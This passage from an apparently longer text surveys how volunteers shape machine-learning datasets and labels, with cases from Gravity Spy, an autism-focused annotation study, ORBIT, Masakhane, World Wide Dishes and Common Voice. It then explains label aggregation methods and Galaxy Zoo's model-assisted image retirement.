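The Crown case is good evidence that volunteers can define a category nearly as well as specialists, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome. LIGO would have had the category anyway, and Soni and colleagues used the expert model for their detailed study of the noise.

Volunteers had more influence on the categories they found first. During trials in 2016 they identified Paired Doves and Helix, and during LIGO's second observing run they found two more, 1080 Line and 1400 Ripple. Paired Doves matters because it resembles the signal from two merging objects, so it could cause a false detection in a search for gravitational waves.

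A new category still needs enough examples to train the model. The first training set contained only 30 examples of Paired Doves, and the model did worse on them than on most other glitches. Average accuracy later rose from 97.1 to 98.2 per cent after the project added the categories 1080 Line and 1400 Ripple, but the developers had also added layers to the network, so the gain can't be attributed to the new categories.

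### Why proposals fail

Volunteers had drafted more than 30 proposals by 2023. Reviewers reject some because the pattern belongs to an existing category, and others because the pattern appeared too briefly. The proposed "Falcon" glitch occurred only for two hours on 20 June 2017, when the Hanford detector had a fault that never recurred.

*Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reviews two later proposals. "Photon Calibrator Meadow", which looks like a field of small flames, came from a malfunction at Livingston in August 2024. The volunteers had worked out the likely cause from the public logs. But most of the glitches occurred in less than an hour, and they stopped once the fault was fixed. The project declined to add the category for now because an option with almost no new examples would confuse both volunteers and the model,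 and experts can already find these glitches by their date.

Volunteers had more success with "Vibration", a category they proposed in May 2019 for irregular glitches lasting one to four seconds. The model had mostly been assigning these glitches to Scattered Light or to a category called Scratchy. When Mackenzie and colleagues checked the Livingston examples against microphone data, 90 per cent coincided with thunderstorms. Some of the rest may have come from human activity such as deliveries of liquid nitrogen. The volunteers had suggested three subtypes, but these often occurred within seconds of each other, which the volunteers couldn't have known because the website showed them only the date. The project decided to add Vibration as a single category six years after the proposal.

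According to the 2023 paper, a review can take many months because reviewers have to check the data, judge whether the glitch still matters and explain any rejection. The project trained physics students to help, but they got busy or moved on. Some volunteer moderators know as much about the detectors as the science team, but they lack access to LIGO's password-protected resources.

On Delgado and colleagues' scale, volunteers who propose categories are collaborating, but experts make the final decision. Expert control is easier to defend here than in many projects, because experts can check a glitch's physical cause and a useless category makes everyone's work harder. The bigger concern is how few volunteers propose categories. Most of the roughly 37,000 people who have volunteered for Gravity Spy only sort glitches into existing categories, and the median volunteer classifies two images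 before leaving.

New kinds of noise keep appearing. Early in LIGO's fourth observing run, which began in 2023, volunteers noticed before the science team did that the model was labelling an unfamiliar glitch as a Whistle with high confidence. Whistle is one of the two categories beginners learn on, so the project considered replacing it at that level. *Performance of iDQ ahead of LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA's fourth observing run* (2024) mentions an updated Gravity Spy model for that run.

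The project has also begun to give volunteers more of the information that experts use. An extension called Gravity Spy 2.0 shows them data from other sensors at the detectors, initially three channels per glitch, so they can look for the causes of glitches as well as their shapes.

### Fewer labels for ableist language

Changing a label scheme can also mean removing categories. Contributors to the feminicide project mostly added or widened categories, but a group who labelled ableist language (language that devalues or discriminates against disabled people) ended up with only two. Rizvi (2025) describes the study in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, and Rizvi, Morales Flores and colleagues (2025) also published it as *From granular grief to binary belief*.

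An autistic researcher led the work. Four of the six annotators were neurodivergent, a broad term that covers autism, ADHD and other differences in how people think. Most of the annotators were graduate students, one was an expert in detecting hate speech, and one also took part as a researcher. None were volunteers from the general public.

The annotators labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit and met after each round to discuss the ones they disagreed on. The first scheme separated explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist and non-ableist sentences. Because one sentence was about a missed webinar, the annotators asked for an "unrelated" label, which the researchers added for the second round. In the third round, the researchers separated general ableist language from language aimed at autistic people, which brought the scheme to six labels. At this stage, the annotators expected finer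 categories to make labelling easier.

The finer categories caused new arguments. Some annotators considered calling autistic people "atypical" explicitly anti-autistic, because the word implies that everyone else is the norm. Others considered it implicit because it wasn't a slur. Annotators also disagreed about whether a slur used against people with various disabilities was ableist or specifically anti-autistic. In the fourth round, the researchers reduced the categories to "anti-autistic", "not anti-autistic" and "unrelated".

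The researchers then held a co-design session by video call. The annotators relabelled sentences alone and in pairs, and designed their own labelling schemes. They decided to merge "unrelated" into "not anti-autistic", which left two labels. They also preferred to drop the distinction between implicit and explicit language, which the researchers had assumed would matter to them.

Agreement among annotators rose from −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It changed little in the third round and ended at a level that Rizvi calls moderate. The two-label scheme gave the highest agreement overall. Having annotators compare two sentences and choose the more ableist one took twice as long as using a scale and gave the lowest agreement among pairs of annotators.

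Some of the improvement could be due to having fewer options, which gives people fewer ways to disagree. Rizvi guarded against this by converting every round's labels to "ableist" or "not ableist" before comparing them. But by the later rounds the annotators also had more practice, more discussion, clearer definitions and a glossary they could add to. Each round used new sentences, which stopped people from repeating remembered answers but may have made some rounds easier than others. With six people and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the labels from these other factors.

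Higher agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are more accurate. Under the final scheme, a sentence that needs more context counts as "not anti-autistic", even if it would look hostile to someone who knew the speaker's tone. Rizvi also warns about the opposite error, in which an annotator who can't tell who is speaking labels an autistic person's reclaimed slur "anti-autistic". A moderation system trained on such labels could censor the people it was meant to protect. The output of a two-label model also doesn't distinguish a slur from a clinical remark about curing autism. Rizvi suggests asking a wider group of autistic people whether the distinction between implicit and explicit language matters to them.

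A follow-up dataset, *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), used the annotators' ideas. The researchers recruited nine undergraduate volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, to label 2,400 sentences from Reddit. Three volunteers labelled each sentence and could see the sentences around it. They could also go back and change earlier labels, which the annotators in the first study had asked to do. The volunteers chose between "ableist", "not ableist" and "needs more context", but after feedback from them the researchers merged the last two when calculating agreement.

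Even so, agreement averaged only 0.25. The people, the sentences and the exact measure differed from those in the first study, so this isn't a direct test of the two-label scheme, but it suggests that a simple scheme can't remove most of the disagreement by itself. Volunteers who finished soon after the training session agreed more with the others, so the training may also have mattered. Rizvi and colleagues used the majority label to test language models and published every volunteer's individual labels alongside it. They did not compare models trained on two labels with models trained on a finer scheme, so it is still unknown whether the annotators' simplification produces a better classifier.

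## Changing which data are collected

Contributors can change which examples a model gets, as well as the label scheme. This matters because adding "raccoon dog" to the scheme does little good if none of a wildlife reserve's cameras is near a raccoon dog. Contributors can choose what to record, recruit people like themselves, write prompts in their own language, and reject collection rules that don't suit them. These choices change a dataset's coverage, meaning the range of people, things and conditions it includes.

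### What an average hides

An overall score can hide the benefits of better coverage as easily as it hides failures on rare items. Suppose 95 per cent of the items in a speech recogniser's test come from people with common accents, and the model gets 5 per cent of those wrong. The remaining items come from people with a rare accent, and the model gets 30 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate weights each group by its size:

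(0.95 × 5%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 4.75% + 1.5% = 6.25%

People with the rare accent then contribute recordings, and the retrained model makes half as many errors on their speech:

(0.95 × 5%) + (0.05 × 15%) = 4.75% + 0.75% = 5.5%

The overall rate has fallen by only 0.75 percentage points. Developers could get the same fall by reducing the error rate for common accents from 5 to about 4.2 per cent and leaving the rate for the rare accent unchanged. Separate scores for each group would show which change occurred, but they require enough test items from the small group and a record of who belongs to it.

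### Videos from blind contributors

ORBIT is a dataset of videos that blind and low-vision people filmed on their phones. It is meant to help developers build teachable object recognisers, and it comes with a direct test of what such data can do for a model. A general recognition app may identify a bunch of keys but not whose they are. A blind person can train a teachable app to find a few of her own belongings by filming and naming them. To learn from so few videos, the model must first be trained on many other people's objects.

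*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset for which researchers at Microsoft and three British universities designed the app, the instructions and the test, while contributors chose which objects to film and what to call them. After user studies, the researchers asked for videos instead of photographs, because a blind person is more likely to capture the object in a video, and with less effort than taking repeated photographs. The final dataset has 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people. The objects include remote controls, wallets, guide canes and Braille readers, and they are often blurred, badly framed or half hidden by a hand.

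ORBIT's contributors controlled the content but little of the method. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) classes ORBIT as a top-down project and notes that it used annotators from a commercial firm.

Massiceti and colleagues trained four types of model on videos from 44 contributors to the ORBIT dataset and tested them on videos from 17 others. They also trained the same types on Meta-Dataset, a standard collection of more than 52 million images. On videos that showed one object at a time, the models trained on ORBIT were right in 65 to 71 per cent of frames, compared with 43 to 61 per cent for those trained on Meta-Dataset. The gain ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of model.

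Some of that gain may have little to do with who filmed the videos, because ORBIT's training and test videos came from the same app and followed the same instructions, while Meta-Dataset consists of still images. A fairer comparison would use videos of similar objects filmed by sighted people. The models were also unreliable. In cluttered scenes, which are closest to real use, the best one was right in 54 per cent of frames, and one model's accuracy dropped to about 25 per cent for some contributors.

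Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the videos. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 clips from 51 contributors to test language models that can also process images and video.

### Choosing which languages to translate

Contributors to Masakhane, an online research community for African languages, had much more control. *Masakhane* (2020) dates the community's founding to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school. Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) explains that members needed no qualifications and voted on meeting agendas. Tutorials taught them to train a translation model, so someone who joined to get school materials in her own language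 could end up building the translator.

Thirty-three members chose the languages they cared about and produced 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with a score on a test set. Most of the models translated from English into one of 39 African languages. Sixteen of the languages they chose were in the "Left-behind" category of a ranking of languages by digital resources.

Members had less influence over the training texts. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of translations made for missionary purposes. But some members gathered new material. A Nigerian team translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member met with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Nekoto and colleagues don't report how the new text affected any model.

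Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages within ten days. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, so they were mostly unlike the religious texts used to train the models. Nekoto and colleagues then used the corrected translations as references to calculate BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

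The Dendi model scored 22 on the religious texts but only 0.3 on the survey, and Nigerian Pidgin fell from 23 to 3. These drops are severe because a corrected version starts from the machine's own wording and should be easier to match than an independent translation. But Yoruba rose from 39 to 86 on the survey, and Swahili rose from 49 to 60 on the talks.

Igbo scored only 12 on the survey, although its model had about as much training data as the Yoruba one. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to dialects, since the Igbo training data mixed several and the volunteer had to choose one when correcting. With so few volunteers, some of the difference could also come from how strict each person was. When two people corrected the same Hausa translations, the resulting scores correlated only modestly (0.56).

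The 2020 models are a starting point, and later work has had six years to improve on them. The community outlasted the models, and in 2025 Hall and colleagues described it as ongoing.

### Dishes missing from the web

Some members of Masakhane's wider circle also helped with World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food. Image generators learn largely from the web, where the cooking of many countries hardly appears. In an April 2024 campaign, volunteers described 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, with dish names in 131 languages. A core team, most of them active in African machine learning, ran the project with "community ambassadors", who recruited and helped volunteers from their own regions.

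Contributors and ambassadors changed both what was collected and how. In focus groups, people suggested further questions for the form. The organisers say that without such advice they wouldn't have known to ask about details like utensils or the time of day people eat a dish. Ambassadors asked for a website that worked on slow 2G connections, and 62 per cent of contributors later used a phone. Ambassadors also objected to the university's consent form, which people could translate but not understand, partly because of terms like "cookies". The organisers worked with them on a short version and linked to the full one. The organisers planned to use mailing lists, but contributors asked for WhatsApp groups and got them.

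World Wide Dishes covers food that web data lacks. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared it with World Cuisines, a dataset of 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and related sites. They found no match for 462 of the 765 dishes in World Wide Dishes, although some may just be spelled differently. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigns to many countries, while World Wide Dishes has separate entries for three Nigerian pottages.

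The organisers used the dish names to test three image generators, and volunteers from six countries judged the pictures. The table shows the results for DALL-E 3, which did best overall, alongside the number of dishes and contributors on the project's leaderboard.

| Country | Dishes contributed | Contributors | DALL-E 3 images showing the right dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 103 | 22 | 16% |
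| Kenya | 87 | 21 | 39% |
| Algeria | 85 | 4 | 29% |
| South Africa | 82 | 15 | 54% |
| Cameroon | 52 | 17 | 15% |
| United States | 33 | 10 | 83% |

When the generators failed to recognize an African dish, they tended to produce a generic soup or stew. The DALL-E models rejected prompts with some names, including "maharagwe ya nazi", a dish of kidney beans in coconut milk from Kenya and Tanzania.

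An average across all six countries would have hidden much of this. But the study used only one wording for its prompts, some images had only one reviewer, and the generators are now old. Magomere and colleagues built the dataset for testing and don't report training a model on it, so it is evidence that contributors can expose gaps but doesn't show that they have closed them. Hall and colleagues' 2025 account still describes the 765 dishes from the 2024 campaign.

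### Languages and accents in Common Voice

Common Voice is a large speech dataset started by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and others check the recordings. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) reports that the project began with English in 2017 and opened to other languages in 2018. According to *Common Voice* (2019), volunteers add a language by translating the website and gathering sentences for people to read. This lets speakers add their own language without waiting for a company to decide that it is worth the money.

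The first version of Mozilla's Common Voice dataset had 1,368 hours of speech in 19 languages. By December 2025, Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) reported 38,932 hours in 289 languages, of which volunteers had validated 25,886 hours. Version 26.0 added 598 hours and four languages, including Khmer and Afaan Oromo (Mozilla, *Release live*, 2026).

Speakers had less control over how the dataset described them. At first, they could only choose an accent from a fixed list, and anyone who wanted a new entry had to propose it through GitHub, a site for programmers. The English list had no entry for African American English. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) cites tests of Mozilla's speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, trained on the English recordings. DeepSpeech made more errors for speakers of Indian English than for speakers of American English, and also did worse for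 speakers of African American English.

Mozilla's staff proposed asking speakers where their accent came from, ideally down to the nearest city. In Mozilla's *Feedback needed*, a forum discussion, volunteers pointed out several problems:

- The form would treat native and non-native speakers differently, but someone might have learned English at a British boarding school and sound like a native speaker.
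- The list of cities was in English and had about 800 entries for China, where one volunteer counted more than 2,500 cities. Chinese speakers had already discussed the matter and preferred provinces.
- People with dysarthria, a speech disorder, had no category. A staff member doubted that one would work, because he thought a model needed at least 1,000 voices.

One volunteer suggested dropping the native/non-native split and asking everyone what had influenced their accent.

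In March 2020, Rubén Martín of Mozilla announced the final strategy in the same thread. After consulting linguists, Mozilla had concluded that people are bad at identifying their own accents. It planned to stop asking about accents and instead ask where people had lived for more than five years, so that linguists could group them later.

After feedback sessions and a survey, Mozilla changed its mind and let speakers describe their accents in their own words or keep using the list. In the new instructions, Mozilla told them that an accent can reflect where they have lived and which other languages they speak. This is much as the volunteer had suggested, though Mozilla doesn't say that the idea came from the volunteer. Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* dates the change to December 2021, while *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023) dates it to mid-2022.

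Mozilla also introduced "variants" for forms of a language that have their own vocabulary and grammar. Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini had counted as accents of Swahili, even though their speakers can't easily understand each other. The word "accent" had made some contributors feel marginalised. Each language community now decides whether to use variants and which ones, up to a limit of ten set by Mozilla, so within that limit communities own the decision in Delgado's terms.

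This is a well-documented change to a dataset, but not to a model. Reid and Williams did not test whether accent categories improve speech recognition, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

### Uneven contributions and unpaid organisers

An open invitation fills gaps unevenly. Four people supplied all 85 Algerian dishes in World Wide Dishes, and one person supplied all 33 from the Philippines, so a country's entries may largely reflect what one family eats. Even Nigeria, which topped the leaderboard, had too few dishes from the Hausa, one of its three main ethnic groups. An ambassador noticed this and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. Self-selection affects the other projects too. In the English part of Common Voice, only 15 per cent of contributors identified themselves as female.

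Volunteers may also prefer recording speech to checking recordings. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that Common Voice's Pashto data grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours in 2025, but volunteers had validated only 975.89 of those hours, or 35 per cent. In version 26.0 as a whole, about a quarter of the read speech and about 40 per cent of the spontaneous (unscripted) speech had yet to be validated.

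Much of the extra work falls on local organisers. One World Wide Dishes ambassador kept posting the link on social media but got few responses, and ended up contacting people one by one. Ambassadors ran WhatsApp groups from their personal accounts, held office hours, and helped contributors fill in missing details. An ambassador completed the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who couldn't get online. Many contributors also had work to do, such as phoning a mother or grandmother to ask how to make a dish.

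The project had no money to pay contributors, which made some ambassadors reluctant to ask friends and relatives for help. Magomere and colleagues intend to pay contributors if they expand the project. Hall and colleagues discuss these problems openly, but their evidence comes from nine of the organisers, not from contributors.

### Authentic data that are hard to use

Data can accurately reflect contributors' lives and still fail a project's technical or legal requirements. Ninety-seven people filmed objects for ORBIT, but the researchers left 20 of them out of the final dataset because their videos didn't meet requirements such as having one video of each object on its own and another showing it among other items. For World Wide Dishes, the organisers deleted photographs whose licence they couldn't confirm, and lost some information about food as a result.

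Self-described accents have a similar problem. Reid and Williams found 164 accents in the English recordings, of which 148 came from speakers' own descriptions and 16 from Mozilla's list. About two-thirds of the descriptions were geographical. Others included "sultry", "academic" and "heavy consonants". The researchers had to merge about ten different ways of writing "Midwestern United States" and split up entries such as "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". Nobody checks whether a description is accurate, and most speakers don't give one.

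Many descriptions also apply to just one speaker, too few to train a model or calculate a meaningful error rate. Even broader categories can be too small. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) reduced 14 English accents in Common Voice to 8 because some had only a few hours of training data. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a linguist standardized the speakers' own descriptions, so that "Scottish (Fife)" became "Scottish English". This made it possible to compare groups, but the merged label can't be used to measure how well a model works in Fife. A project can avoid this loss by publishing both the speaker's own words and the broader category.

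## Combining volunteers' labels and dividing the work with a model

An aggregation rule that merges several people's labels into one loses detail, just as merging accents into broader categories does. Researchers chose the aggregation rule in all the projects below, and their choice affects which volunteers' answers reach the model.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule for combining labels is a majority vote. When there are many options, projects often use a plurality vote, in which the most popular label wins even if fewer than half the volunteers chose it. Neither rule needs information about the volunteers, and anyone can check the result by hand.

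Voting helps if volunteers are usually right and make different mistakes. If five people choose between "fox" and "jackal", each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. But if a shadow makes the fox look like a jackal, all five may make the same mistake, and five more votes won't fix it.

Volunteers' combined answers can be good enough for practical use. *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* reports that volunteers' counts were 91 and 92 per cent accurate compared with experts' counts. These figures are on the high side because the researchers used the best-performing aggregation method and left out weaker data from a pilot phase.

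### Weighting votes by reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless volunteers equal weight. Suppose a volunteer who is right 90 per cent of the time says there is a fox in a picture, and two volunteers who are each right 60 per cent of the time say there isn't. Suppose also that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, so the odds are 1 to 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor for each vote. The factor is the chance of that vote if the answer is yes, divided by its chance if the answer is no. The first volunteer says yes to 90 per cent of pictures with a fox and 10 per cent of those without, so her factor is 0.9/0.1. The other two say no to 40 per cent of pictures with a fox and 60 per cent of those without. If the three make their mistakes independently, the odds of yes are:

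1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 0.8, so the answer is probably yes, although the majority said no. Outvoting the first volunteer would take six of the less reliable ones.

The calculation requires an estimate of each person's reliability. One way to get it is to mix in items that experts have already labelled, as Gravity Spy does for beginners. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works without an answer key:

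1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Compare each volunteer's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often she gives each label to items of each category.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each category is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For an item that volunteers 1, 2 and 3 have labelled, step 3 uses this formula:

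P(c) ∝ s(c) × e₁(c, l₁) × e₂(c, l₂) × e₃(c, l₃)

Here s(c) is the estimated share of all items that belong to category c, and e₁(c, l₁) is how often volunteer 1 gives items in that category the label she chose, l₁. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Each volunteer has a separate error rate for each category, so someone who labels every jackal a fox can still be trusted to identify badgers.

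Many volunteers label too few items for their individual reliability to be estimated. De Lellis, Nakayama and Porfiri (2019), in *Using demographics toward efficient data classification in citizen science*, therefore estimated reliability for groups of people. In their data, 88 volunteers judged whether an object in each of 31 photographs of the Gowanus Canal, a highly polluted waterway in Brooklyn, threatened the environment. The researchers used about half of the volunteers to estimate accuracy at each level of education, or at each level of interest in the environment. They then weighted the other volunteers' votes by these estimates, which gave more accurate results than a majority vote.

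This method can give a person's vote less weight because of her schooling, before she has labelled anything. That may be tolerable when volunteers are labelling objects in a canal, especially since the project used only photographs on which the researchers had agreed unanimously. It would be much harder to defend when they are judging whether a news article blames a murdered woman for her death.

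### Brain scans and braindr

Weighting works best when experts can supply reliable answers. In braindr, a web app for checking the quality of brain scans, volunteers looked for problems such as blurring caused by a child moving in the scanner. *Combining Citizen Science and Deep Learning to Amplify Expertise in Neuroimaging* (Keshavan, Yeatman and Rokem, 2019) used 722 scans from a study of children's brains. Four experts, including Keshavan, rated whole scans, and the researchers selected 100 that the experts had confidently passed and 100 they had confidently failed.

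Volunteers saw slices from all 722 scans, usually five per brain, and swiped right to pass a slice or left to fail it. In a month, 261 people gave more than 80,000 ratings. The researchers kept only the ratings from the 65 people who had rated the most slices from the experts' set. A program then learned how much weight to give each person by comparing their ratings with the experts' verdicts. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the weighted score from the image alone.

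They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good slice higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1.

| Method | AUC against the experts |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' ratings, equal weights | 0.95 |
| Volunteers' ratings, weighted | 0.97 |
| Neural network trained on the weighted ratings | 0.99 |
| Classifier built on specialised scan-checking software | 0.99 |

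Simple averaging was already very accurate, and weighting added little. Keshavan and colleagues suggest that the network may have outperformed the ratings it learned from because it is more consistent than people. Using the network's scores to exclude scans also changed a scientific result. With every scan included, the children's grey matter appeared to shrink by 2.6 cubic centimetres a year. Excluding scans that scored below 0.7 raised the estimate to about 4.3, which matched an earlier study, and a stricter cutoff of 0.9 raised it to 5.3.

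The test was easy because it left out every scan the experts were unsure about. Most of the volunteers were neuroscientists, since the researchers had advertised on their own Twitter accounts. The app gave a point for each rating but withheld it from anyone who voted against a clear majority. This may have discouraged careless swiping, but it also gave people a reason to guess what others would say, which makes votes less independent.

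### Disagreement that isn't error

If a question has no single right answer, weighting can silence a minority. Suppose ten people label 100 sentences as hostile to autistic people or not. Three of the ten are autistic, and they mark 20 sentences as hostile that the other seven consider harmless. The majority label for all 20 is "not hostile", so a method like Dawid and Skene's would estimate that the three are right about 80 per cent of the time. It might estimate 95 per cent for the other seven, who make occasional mistakes.

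A new sentence then goes to the three autistic people, who call it hostile, and to two of the others, who don't. A majority vote would record it as hostile. With one reliability figure per person and even prior odds, the weighted odds of "hostile" are:

(0.8/0.2)³ × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 0.18

This is a probability of about 15 per cent, so the three lose a vote that they would have won under majority rule. The arithmetic is the same as for the fox, and it can't distinguish people who misread a picture, as in that example, from people who only disagreed with the majority, as in this one. Both get a low reliability.

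A gentler formula can limit the damage. Galaxy Zoo, a Zooniverse project in which volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies, has weighted some of its past results by how often a volunteer agrees with others:

w = min(1, (k/0.6)^8.5)

Here k is the volunteer's average agreement with other people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who scores at least 0.6 gets a full vote, so ordinary disagreement doesn't reduce a volunteer's influence. A score of 0.5 reduces the vote to about a fifth, and a score of 0.3 almost eliminates it.

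Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) decided not to use the weighting formula in Cosmic Dawn, a recent round of *Galaxy Zoo*, because it would have reduced the weight of votes from only 0.8 per cent of logged-in volunteers. In earlier rounds, weighting had mainly removed the votes of a few people who answered "star or artifact" hundreds of times, probably because that answer took them straight to the next image. In Cosmic Dawn, the same answer led to more questions, which the team had added for other reasons, and the problem disappeared.

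Contributors can also talk through a disagreement, as Wikipedia editors do in a system called Wikibench. But discussion takes far more time than applying a formula, and Cosmic Dawn alone collected almost four million classifications.

### Soft labels

A project can also keep the disagreement in the data. A soft label records the share of people who chose each category. If three volunteers say "fox" and two say "jackal", the soft label is 60 per cent fox and 40 per cent jackal. In training, a common formula for the model's error on one picture is:

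error = −[0.6 × log p(fox) + 0.4 × log p(jackal)]

The error is smallest when the model also gives 60 per cent to fox and 40 per cent to jackal. With a majority label, the weights would be 1 and 0, and training would push the model towards complete certainty about a picture on which the volunteers disagreed.

Soft labels let whoever uses the data decide how much agreement to require. Penguin Watch, a Zooniverse project with cameras at Antarctic penguin colonies, publishes the share of volunteers who marked each bird as an adult or a chick. Jones, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Time-lapse imagery and volunteer classifications from the Zooniverse Penguin Watch project*, call these shares estimated probabilities. That term slightly overstates what the shares show, because ten volunteers can all mistake a distant chick for an adult.

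Soft labels need more votes than majority labels. If 60 per cent of all volunteers would say "fox", the share in a random group of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, compared with 8 points in a group of 40. A soft label also doesn't show who disagreed. In the invented example, "30 per cent hostile" could mean that all three autistic people chose "hostile" or that any other three did. Publishing each person's labels separately, as AUTALIC does, solves this only if users also know something about the people who gave them.

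### Galaxy Zoo's vote shares as training targets

Galaxy Zoo trains its models to predict how volunteers would vote. Volunteers first say whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc. If it has features, they answer more questions, for example about its spiral arms. Suppose that k out of N volunteers choose "featured", and the model predicts that a share p would do so. An early version of the model aimed to make this score as high as possible:

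k × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The score is highest when p equals k/N, the share of volunteers who chose the answer. A wrong prediction lowers the score more when more people voted. If 4 out of 5 or 32 out of 40 volunteers choose "featured", the best prediction is 0.8 in both cases, but the same wrong prediction lowers the score eight times as much in the second. The model can therefore learn from galaxies with only a few votes without relying on them too heavily.

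*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) explains why the developers used raw vote counts rather than estimates of how people would have voted if the galaxy had been closer to Earth. The estimates may be nearer to the galaxy's true shape, but a model can't learn to recognise spiral arms that are too faint to appear in the picture.

In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) replaced the formula with one that handles questions with several answers and predicts a range of likely vote shares. They trained the model on part of a set of 7.5 million volunteer classifications of 314,000 galaxies. Two volunteers, Elisabeth Baeten and Christine Macmillan, are co-authors of the paper, and their listed affiliation is "Citizen Scientist".

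Walmsley and colleagues report that their model was about 99 per cent accurate on galaxies where volunteers were confident, meaning that more than 80 per cent chose the same answer. For some questions, this leaves out most of the data. When asked whether a galaxy has a bar across its centre, volunteers were confident about only 543 of the 2,859 relevant test galaxies. The model matched the most popular answer for 82 per cent of all 2,859. But accuracy means little for the galaxies where volunteers were not confident because, as the researchers point out, many have no meaningful correct answer.

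A better test of the model is how closely its predictions match the vote shares of a very large group. The project had mistakenly uploaded 387 galaxies more than once, so each had over 75 votes. On these galaxies, the model's predictions were about as accurate as the vote shares from ten volunteers.

### Retiring images

Once a model can predict the vote, a project can ask fewer people. Even without a model, most projects retire an image (stop showing it) once they have enough answers. Penguin Watch retires an image if none of the first four volunteers sees an animal; otherwise, ten people look at it. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* describes similar rules for camera-trap projects, such as retiring an image after five matching answers or after ten answers without a consensus.

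Zooniverse automates such decisions with software called Caesar. Fortson, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse*, describe its four parts. On the wildlife reserve's website, they could work like this:

- An extractor takes the answer "fox" from a volunteer's click.
- A reducer adds it to the earlier answers, giving four votes for fox and one for jackal.
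- A rule checks whether any animal has at least four votes.
- An effect retires the picture or sends it to a different group of volunteers.

Biologists could also attach a model's prediction to each picture and use it in the rules. Camera CATalogue, a project that identifies animals in photographs, normally showed each photograph to five volunteers. With Caesar, it could retire a photograph if the first two volunteers agreed with the model. This reduced human effort by 43 per cent with no loss of overall accuracy. But a rule like this can't catch errors that volunteers and the model share, such as calling a raccoon dog a fox when raccoon dogs aren't on the list.

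Projects can also send hard cases to people. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* did this with active learning, a method that picks the examples whose labels would improve the model the most. The developers ran several randomly altered copies of the model on each galaxy and picked the galaxies on which the copies confidently disagreed. The project asked for 40 votes on each of these and about five on each of the others.

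### How much effort projects save

Cosmic Dawn began without a model, which makes it a good test of how much volunteer effort a model saves. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. For the remaining 30,676, the team used Galaxy Zoo's model, Zoobot, and retrained it weekly on the new votes. The project retired an image if the model was 90 per cent confident that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would choose "features or disk".

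Zoobot retired 77.8 per cent of the second batch early, including 528 images that had received no votes. The average image needed 14 votes instead of 40. The table compares this result with others, including one from *Help Me to Help You*, which tested whether volunteers could label similar images in groups.

| Project | Change | Saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera CATalogue | Two volunteers who agree with the model can replace five | 43% less effort | Project results |
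| Supernova Hunters | Volunteers label groups of similar images | Up to 87% less effort | Simulation |
| Galaxy Zoo | Active learning | At least 8 times faster | Simulation |
| Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn | Model retires images unlikely to show features | 2.4 to 2.9 times faster | Live project |

The saving in live use was much smaller than the fivefold gain predicted by the Cosmic Dawn team's simulation, although the simulation had predicted the share of images that the model would retire almost exactly. Hard images limited the saving. About 23 per cent of the second batch still needed 40 votes or more, which adds up to roughly nine votes per image when averaged across the whole batch. Even if the other images had needed no votes, the work would have gone only about 4.4 times faster.

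The retirement rule also made no allowance for gravitational lenses, rare galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, although the team wanted volunteers to look for them. The rule depended only on whether a galaxy was likely to have visible features, and the model did not predict answers to the question about rare features. Towards the end of the project, the team put 22,587 images that volunteers had not fully classified into a mobile app and asked people to check them for lenses.

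### What happens to volunteers' interest

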